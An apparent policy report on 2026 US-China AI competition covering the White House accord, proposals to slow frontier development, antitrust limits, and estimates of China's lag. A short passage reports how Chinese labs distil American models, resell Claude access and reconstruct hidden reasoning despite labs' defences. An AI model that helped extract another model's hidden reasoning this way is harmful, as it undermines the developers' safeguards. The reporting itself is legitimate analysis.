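On 29 September, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI joined Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

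Anthropic had asked in June for "strong regulation", written by Congress or regulators, that would apply equally to every frontier developer. The accord gave it common standards but no regulation. The administration had also drafted an order for something firmer, a self-regulatory organisation covering companies with state-of-the-art models, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that the effort stalled.

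Outside audits might catch a careless lab, but they don't limit how fast a careful one can go, so the accord does little about the collective action problem that Anthropic cited when it dropped its promise to pause. The accord may still influence the companies. They have known since June that Washington can hurt them without a statute, and breaking a public promise to the president would easily attract its attention.

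With the task force's report not due until early 2027, the companies ended 2026 still relying largely on promises and on officials' goodwill.

### How China figured in each decision

| Dispute | What the labs wanted | What Washington did | Role of China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight order, May | OpenAI was for it, Musk and Zuckerberg reportedly against | Postponed it, then signed it with a shorter review | A rival who might catch up |
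| Mythos 5 and Fable 5, June | Anthropic wanted to keep them available | Imposed export controls for 18 days | A spy who might misuse them |
| GPT-5.6, June | OpenAI wanted a broad launch | Had it limited to about 20 customers for 13 days | Little; officials cited the model's capability |
| Slowdown, September | Amodei, Altman and Musk endorsed it | Refused to back it | A rival who might catch up |
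| Accord, September | Anthropic had asked for binding rules | Agreed voluntary ones | Not prominent in the terms |

Trump cited China in May and September as a reason to leave the labs alone, but Lutnick cited it in June as a reason to shut down two models. The administration rejected a licensing system on principle, then improvised one in a weekend. The difference seems to be whether officials were responding to a specific alarm. Fear of losing the race was enough to delay or defeat general rules, but it gave the labs little protection once the government thought it had found a flaw in a particular model.

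Events in June also showed that the labs need the government's consent to race, at least when it comes to selling their models. Washington took one lab's best models off the market in a day and held back another's with a request. But nobody in these disputes ordered a lab to go faster. Even when Trump declined to restrain the companies in September, he didn't stop them from restraining themselves. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI halted much of the work on its most capable models, and the government issued no public order to resume it.

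Trump's refusal seems to reflect a narrative that no longer depends on the companies that spread it. He gave almost the same reason in May, when Musk reportedly opposed oversight, as in September, when Musk supported a slowdown. As Graylin and Rosenwasser point out, the leading labs had argued for years that they couldn't slow down because China wouldn't. Trump kept using that argument after some of the labs changed their minds.

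That reading has limits. Trump may have disliked regulation and wanted to beat China without any help from the labs. Nor has the whole industry changed its position. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had helped to launch the super PAC Leading the Future only a year before Altman endorsed a slowdown. Altman and Musk also gave up very little by agreeing with Amodei in public, particularly if they expected the president to say no.

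Whatever his reason, his refusal left the American labs without the one body that could hold them all to a slowdown. If he refused out of fear of China, the rivalry between the two states was helping to sustain the race, even though no official had told the labs to hurry.

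## What would slow the race, and how China might respond

After Trump refused in September 2026 to back a slowdown, there were still other ways to get one. A lab could slow down on its own, the American labs could agree to do so together, Congress could order them to, or Washington and Beijing could make a deal. A wider arrangement leaves out fewer competitors but requires more people to agree.

### Amodei's proposal

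On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay setting out the idea that Trump rejected. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), the proposal had three steps: outside evaluators would work inside the labs, the companies would coordinate their pace, and countries would cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, but neither company promised to slow down.

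Amodei also argued that American companies could slow down only so much. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, quotes him as writing that pacing is "limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes". If they slowed by more than that, he argued, Chinese projects that hadn't slowed would pull ahead, so he wanted to keep the lead as large as possible. If he is right, q in the delay formula would stay low while the delay was shorter than the lead, then rise steeply.

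This assumes that Chinese labs would advance at the same speed whatever American labs did, and they may not. Only if that assumption holds does a seven-month lead let America delay by up to seven months without falling behind.

### One lab on its own

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026, so a lab can slow itself down. But if the labs are mainly racing each other, a lab's rivals carry on when it pauses, and frontier progress hardly slows. Rendall and colleagues connect this to the "unilateralist's curse", in which even developers who are trying to be responsible will disagree about what is safe, and the least cautious can determine the outcome for everyone.

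If governments drive the race, restraint by one lab also fails, because a government that wants speed can give its contracts, permits and chips to a more willing company. If the rivalries between labs and between governments intensify each other, one lab's restraint might weaken the argument that stopping is too risky, but only if the lab doesn't then fall behind and become an example of that risk.

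If Anthropic alone held back a model for six months, that wouldn't slow Chinese labs much either, because they could learn from OpenAI's models in the meantime. When American safeguards hindered Moonshot, it reportedly turned to models from Google and Meta.

Embedded evaluators could still make a wider agreement easier. A lab that promises to slow down has an incentive to cheat, and its rivals can't see its training runs. An independent evaluator working at the lab might be able to tell them whether it has slowed down.

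### An agreement among American labs

If labs drive the race, a joint slowdown by the leading American companies would address its cause directly. All 17 models that took the top spot on Epoch AI's index between February 2024 and June 2026 were American, so a handful of companies could slow progress at the frontier without Beijing's agreement. The firm in the worked example refuses to slow down alone but would accept a joint delay.

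The agreement might be illegal, however. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts treat a pact to limit output as one of the clearest violations. A promise to build weaker models, or to build them later, could look much like such a pact. Good intentions aren't a reliable defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was the problem. Labs that told a judge that competition makes AI unsafe would be making nearly the same argument.

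Labs can share safety research and testing methods with much less legal risk than they would face if they agreed on how fast to develop AI. To agree on speed, they would probably want the government to protect them from antitrust claims. The Justice Department could choose not to sue, but states and private parties could still bring cases. Congress could pass an exemption. The Defense Production Act also lets the president approve voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence, and gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust claims. For either of these, the labs would need help from politicians who had so far declined to slow them down.

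The agreement would also have to include companies that don't want it. In an August 2026 essay that Rendall and colleagues quote, Zuckerberg called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, sounds more worried, though he once told Congress that China was outspending America on AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, he published an essay on 22 November saying that AI researchers would have to leave the "default path" if people were to keep control. He was warning about the risk rather than offering to slow down.

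If Washington drives the race, it could break up the agreement, and antitrust law would be a convenient way to do so. If each rivalry intensifies the other, the agreement might last only until a Chinese lab releases another strong model. Senior officials were talking about sanctions within days of Kimi K3's release.

### Binding American rules

A law would remove the antitrust problem, since companies don't collude by obeying a statute, and it would also remove the temptation to cheat on a voluntary deal. It suits a race driven by labs, because each firm would slow down if its rivals had to as well. In a race driven by states, the government would have to restrain itself, and the fear that makes it race also makes it unlikely to pass the law. If the rivalries between labs and between states intensify each other, the law could ease both, provided that America stayed far enough ahead for Congress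 to keep it.

Some politicians want such a law. Representative Yassamin Ansari responded to Wang's essay by urging Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency" and ban artificial superintelligence, according to VOA. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump said after his November trip to China that he was open to "reasonable" regulation but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". Any rule that really slowed the frontier labs would cost their investors a great deal, so Trump would probably have refused Ansari's proposal.

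A law's effect would depend on what it restricts. A cap on computing power would slow training and experiments, and inspectors can at least count chips. A limit on automated research would target a fast takeoff more directly, but it isn't obvious where coding help ends and automated research begins.

ChinaTalk, in an analysis of how an American slowdown would affect China, points out that holding models back for longer safety tests isn't pacing, because the labs keep building. The delay may not even make them hurry less, since if every lab has to wait six months after finishing a model, the first to finish still releases first.

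### How much Chinese labs gain from following

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese labs are about 6–7 months behind American ones and would be about 13–14 months behind if they couldn't follow them. It compares the Chinese labs to cyclists who ride behind the leader, where there is less wind. Labs can follow through distillation or by using secrets stolen by spies. A lab that is a few months behind can also copy proven efficiency tricks, read about promising techniques, or wait for training data to get cheaper. For example, a Chinese lab could buy a set of practice tasks for a tenth of what an American lab paid when the set was new a few months earlier, and spend the savings elsewhere.

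The estimate of the current gap relies mainly on Epoch AI's average of seven months. Epoch dates models by their public release, which probably understates the gap, since OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models in-house for months while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk would add about two months to correct for this, but its headline figures don't include the correction.

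The analysis bases its estimate of the gap without fast-following on work by the Institute for Progress. The leading American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, counting what Chinese labs rent abroad. Given how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, that should put them about 13 months ahead. Using evidence such as DeepSeek's distillation experiments with its R1 model, the institute estimated that distillation closes about 6.5 months of that gap, or half. ChinaTalk suspects that fast-following as a whole closes a bit more, since distillation is only part of it.

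The remaining 6.5 months are close to Epoch's estimate of seven. The match is reassuring if the two estimates are independent, but less so if the institute already had a gap of about that size in mind when it chose how much distillation to assume. Evidence on distillation is scarce, so the institute could have justified a range of assumptions.

The 13-month estimate also probably still includes some benefit from fast-following. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used for training was growing about 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a 16-fold advantage would be a lead of about two years. The lead is only 13 months if algorithms are also improving quickly and Chinese labs get the improvements at about the same time as American labs. Without American ideas, Chinese labs might therefore be more than 13 months behind.

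### What a slowdown would cost

A 16-fold advantage is four doublings. If each doubling is worth the same, each is worth about 3.25 months (13 ÷ 4). This gives a rough estimate of how far a limit on computing power would set the American labs back. The last column assumes that Chinese labs still win back half of the lead.

| Cut in American labs' computing power | Remaining advantage over Chinese labs | Lead without distillation | Lead with distillation |
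|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16-fold | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8-fold | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |
| Three quarters | 4-fold | 6.5 months | 3.3 months |

So the American labs would still be ahead even if they gave up three quarters of their computing power. These figures are illustrative and don't come from ChinaTalk, though it uses the same reasoning to conclude that limits of this kind would take away a chunk of the lead but probably not all of it.

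By the same arithmetic, chip export controls are a rather slow way to build up a lead for pacing. If Chinese labs lost a quarter of their computing power, America's advantage would rise from 16-fold to about 21-fold, which would add less than a month and a half to the 13-month lead. To add 3.25 months, Washington would have to halve their computing power.

A general slowdown also looks likely to shrink the American lead by less than Amodei's savings account comparison suggests. Suppose American labs fall six months behind where they would otherwise have been. If Chinese labs keep going at their old speed, the lead shrinks from 6.5 months to half a month. But suppose the chip shortage alone would leave Chinese labs 13 months behind, and they win back half of any such lead by copying. The slowdown then cuts the 13 months to 7, and the American lead is half of that, or 3.5 months. On this view,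 American labs could lose 13 months before China caught up, and even then Chinese labs couldn't overtake them by copying. They would have to do the last part of the research themselves, with far fewer chips.

If this is right, the United States could regulate without waiting for a deal with China, as ChinaTalk argues. But Washington might not consider the slower pace safe. A lead of 3.5 months is about half of what America had, and the officials who worried about a seven-month lead wouldn't be reassured by a shorter one.

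### A six-month release delay

In ChinaTalk's example of release delays, fast-following puts China about six months ahead of where it would otherwise be. If American labs wait six months longer before each release, Chinese labs go without about half a year's worth of new models to copy, and the gap between the two sides may stay much the same.

The gap between released American and Chinese models can differ from the gap between the best Chinese models and the best models inside American labs. Suppose both gaps start at seven months, ignoring the time that labs already hold models back.

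| How Chinese labs react to a six-month delay | Gap between released models | Gap with models inside American labs |
|---|---|---|
| They fall back by the full six months | 7 months | 13 months |
| They fall back by three months | 4 months | 10 months |
| They don't fall back at all | 1 month | 7 months |

ChinaTalk argues that delaying releases would probably sustain America's true lead over China, and might widen it. In the worst case for America, Chinese models would almost catch up with the American models available to customers, but the American labs' true lead would not shrink. In the best case, the public gap would stay the same while the gap between unreleased models nearly doubled. The labs would lose revenue, though ChinaTalk doubts that all of it would go to Chinese competitors.

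Delaying the release of American models protects the lead only up to a point, because Chinese labs can't lose more than they gain from fast-following, which is about 6.5 months on these estimates. With a delay of a year, they would be at most 13.5 months behind the models inside American labs and 1.5 months behind the released ones.

The middle row is probably more realistic than the top one, because Chinese labs could still distill the models that were already public, read papers and hire people. A delay also gives spies longer to steal a model that nobody else has.

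If a lab uses an unreleased model to build the next one, a wider gap between its internal and released models means outsiders see the results six months later than they do now. The rule would then keep America ahead, but it would also hide more of a takeoff from the public unless it gave evaluators access to unreleased models.

### Would the estimates hold up?

Distillation may already be getting harder. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect attempts to extract it. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic has early evidence that this cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%. OpenAI reports that its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. If these reductions last, Chinese labs have already lost some of the benefit of distillation without any slowdown, so delaying releases would deprive them of less.

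These defences may not last, because Anthropic expects attackers to find ways round them. A grey market in China resells access to Claude through servers abroad, and some resellers also sell their customers' prompts and Claude's answers as training data. Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and training other models on these reconstructions greatly improved them.

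Hiding a model's reasoning protects its coding ability least. When a developer uses Claude to edit files and run tests, the sequence of actions remains visible, and a Chinese lab can check whether the code works without seeing the model's reasoning. Of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Chinese labs in February, about 13 million came from MiniMax, which focused on coding by AI agents. Alibaba's campaign, which Anthropic reported in September, involved 151 million exchanges and targeted software engineering and long tasks.

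This matters because AI research is mostly software work. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese labs have gained the most from American models in coding, and are also closest to them there. The average gap of seven months may therefore overstate America's lead in the skill that a fast takeoff most depends on. But coding is also where Chinese labs would lose the most if they stopped getting new American models.

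The estimates assume that Chinese labs are not unusually good at making the most of limited computing power. If a chip shortage led them to find better algorithms, they would depend on America less than the estimates suggest. Anson Ho of Epoch AI sees little reason to expect this, since labs with more computing power can try more ideas, and ChinaTalk agrees. Chinese labs have produced some well-known efficiency gains, but American labs can copy them.

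This arithmetic would be less reliable in a fast takeoff, because it measures progress in months and assumes that a month is worth about the same to everyone. Suppose American labs stop just short of automating their research, and a Chinese lab reaches the same point 13 months later and carries on. The Chinese lab would then speed up while the American labs stood still, and a lead that took years to build could disappear in weeks. Such a pause is safe only while China remains short of the threshold, or if American labs can restart quickly when China gets close. A slowdown that only stretches out ordinary progress carries less of this risk.

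### Building a lead in order to spend it

In June 2024, Aschenbrenner argued that America should compete fiercely to build a large lead, so that it could "cash in" part of that lead when needed, for example by doing extra safety work during the takeoff. In his plan, Washington would also use its lead to oversee an international safety regime.

Rendall and colleagues find it unclear how this would work. Aschenbrenner assumed that America could reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and that it could then either intimidate Beijing into accepting its terms or overthrow the Chinese government at an acceptable cost. He feared that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent, but an American monopoly might help a dictator in the United States. He also assumed that Washington would want to spend its lead on safety, whereas the Trump administration had shown little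 concern about whether superintelligence would do what people intended.

The last objection is probably the strongest, because something like a test of it took place in September 2026. America had a lead of several months, and the heads of three leading labs publicly supported using some of it, but Trump declined. A different president might decide otherwise, but saving up a lead isn't much use if whoever is in charge at the time prefers to keep it.

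Qian thinks the problem goes deeper than one president. When she visited Washington, several people told her that America should tighten export controls and stop distillation so that it could feel comfortable about pacing. She asked how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She writes that, judging by the policies, the implicit answer is "the larger, the better".

She argues that the fear persists despite good news about the lead because it draws on more than the quality of the best models. People point to China's strength in talent, electricity or data, or in selling and spreading AI, and conclude that it must be about to catch up. She calls these arguments the "but China" bundle and thinks most of them have little to do with the frontier. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but industry uses almost two thirds of it, and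 power can't replace missing chips. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Chinese text makes up only about 1.1% of the web, so labs in both countries train their models on much the same pages.

Qian's evidence is stronger for a short slowdown than for a long one. The study of researchers can't count young people who trained in China and never left, as many of DeepSeek's staff did. Cheap electricity also helps run inefficient chips, so it would matter more if Huawei's chips proved good enough for frontier training. Qian claims that none of this could change who leads during a slowdown, which seems right if the slowdown lasts months but doubtful if it lasts many years.

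Officials could answer her by setting a threshold in advance, for example by promising to slow down as long as independent tests show America at least four months ahead. The argument would then be about measurements rather than feelings. Officials could still abandon the promise as soon as something alarmed them, and Anthropic's old commitment to pause shows that such promises may not last.

According to Frudd, Treasury Secretary Bessent made the opposing case on 20 November, calling Chinese models dangerous and arguing that America's best protection against them was for its own labs to stay at the frontier. If attackers will soon have strong Chinese models, slowing American labs leaves everyone else with weaker protection. This is a serious objection to limits on computing power or research, but a weaker one to a release delay, because the labs could give a finished model to hospitals, banks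 and power companies first, much as Anthropic limited Mythos 5 to partners who work on defence.

### How Beijing might respond

Even if Chinese labs would slow down when American ones did, the Chinese government might not want them to. It could see a chance to get ahead and put its scarce chips into one programme. But Rendall and colleagues think American talk of a race might push China into racing, and an American slowdown would give Beijing less reason to fear being left behind. China's published plans don't show which way its leaders would see a slowdown.

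The measures meant to make pacing safe could also make China less willing to cooperate. Under Amodei's plan, America would slow down while trying to keep chips and model outputs from Chinese labs, so China would have to slow down whether it agreed or not. But his last step, global cooperation, requires China's consent. After Washington restricted Chinese labs' use of overseas chips in November, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later that month, so Beijing could retaliate by letting the ban resume, without building AI any faster.

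Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told the newspaper that China badly needed to stop the escalation of export controls, and advised it to hold off on new limits on rare earths. If Beijing shares her view, America could offer to ease chip controls in exchange for limits on Chinese labs. But Washington would then give up part of the lead that makes its own slowdown feel safe.

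### What an agreement would have to do

If the two governments drive the race, an agreement between them is the only one of these measures that addresses the cause. If labs drive it, an agreement would do little unless each government also binds its own companies, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would still be competing with each other. If the rivalry between labs and the rivalry between governments intensify each other, even a modest deal could help, since lobbyists and officials would find it harder to argue that the other side will never hold back.

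An agreement to slow down would need a way to verify compliance that both sides accept. Rendall and colleagues doubt that restrictions could hold forever, because better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware. They see more hope in joint safety research, which might succeed even if everything else fails. Whoever deployed superintelligence first would then be more likely to know how to control it, which would make the race less dangerous but wouldn't slow it.

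Countries can also share safety research more easily than they can agree to slow down. If the other side breaks the agreement, a country that shared a good testing method has lost little, but one that slowed down can lose its lead.

### The dialogue since September

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. In September 2026, during a round of talks in the United States, they held their first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent led the American side and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in Taiwan's United Daily News. Because the same officials also negotiate tariffs, they can easily exchange concessions on AI for concessions on tariffs, but a trade dispute could also interrupt the AI talks.

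During Xi's state visit later that month, the governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official versions, which are nearly identical, except that the Americans wrote "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese wrote "AI". Both governments described the purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits. The next exchange was due by November in the American version and in November in the Chinese one.

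Bessent was more specific in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The two countries could cooperate in this way while still racing, and Bessent said plainly that they would keep competing.

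Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi asked for closer coordination so that AI would always remain under human control, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, a Brazilian report. Trump told the regional summit there that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The Chinese account of their meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times reported no major breakthrough. The two governments still had not settled the details of the incident channel.

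The most concrete result came out after the talks, when Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI shouldn't carry out major military actions by itself, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA points out that no written statement from the talks included this. Neither government has explained what counts as a major action, how much human involvement is enough, or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

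Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, welcomed the idea. He told VOA that China's army had sought to use AI to decide faster than its opponents, and that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommended. So the understanding could reduce the risk of an accidental war. It doesn't affect how quickly labs improve their models, and Bessent said it had nothing to do with competition.

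Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails", and said elsewhere that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". These statements are hard to reconcile with his speech in Shenzhen unless he meant that each country would write its own rules. According to Frudd, Trump also repeated that "whoever wins SI wins".

In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, published in the Chinese outlet Caixin on 24 November, Gilad Abiri (2026) suggested that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. A common testing standard would be more useful than a hotline if it led both countries to require the same delays, because neither could then claim that its own caution gave the other an advantage.

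The two sides confirmed 27 November for the next session, according to United Daily News. No account of the session seems to have appeared by the start of December, so it isn't clear whether it took place. The agenda Bessent had described covered testing methods and incident alerts, but no limit on how fast either country's labs could develop AI.
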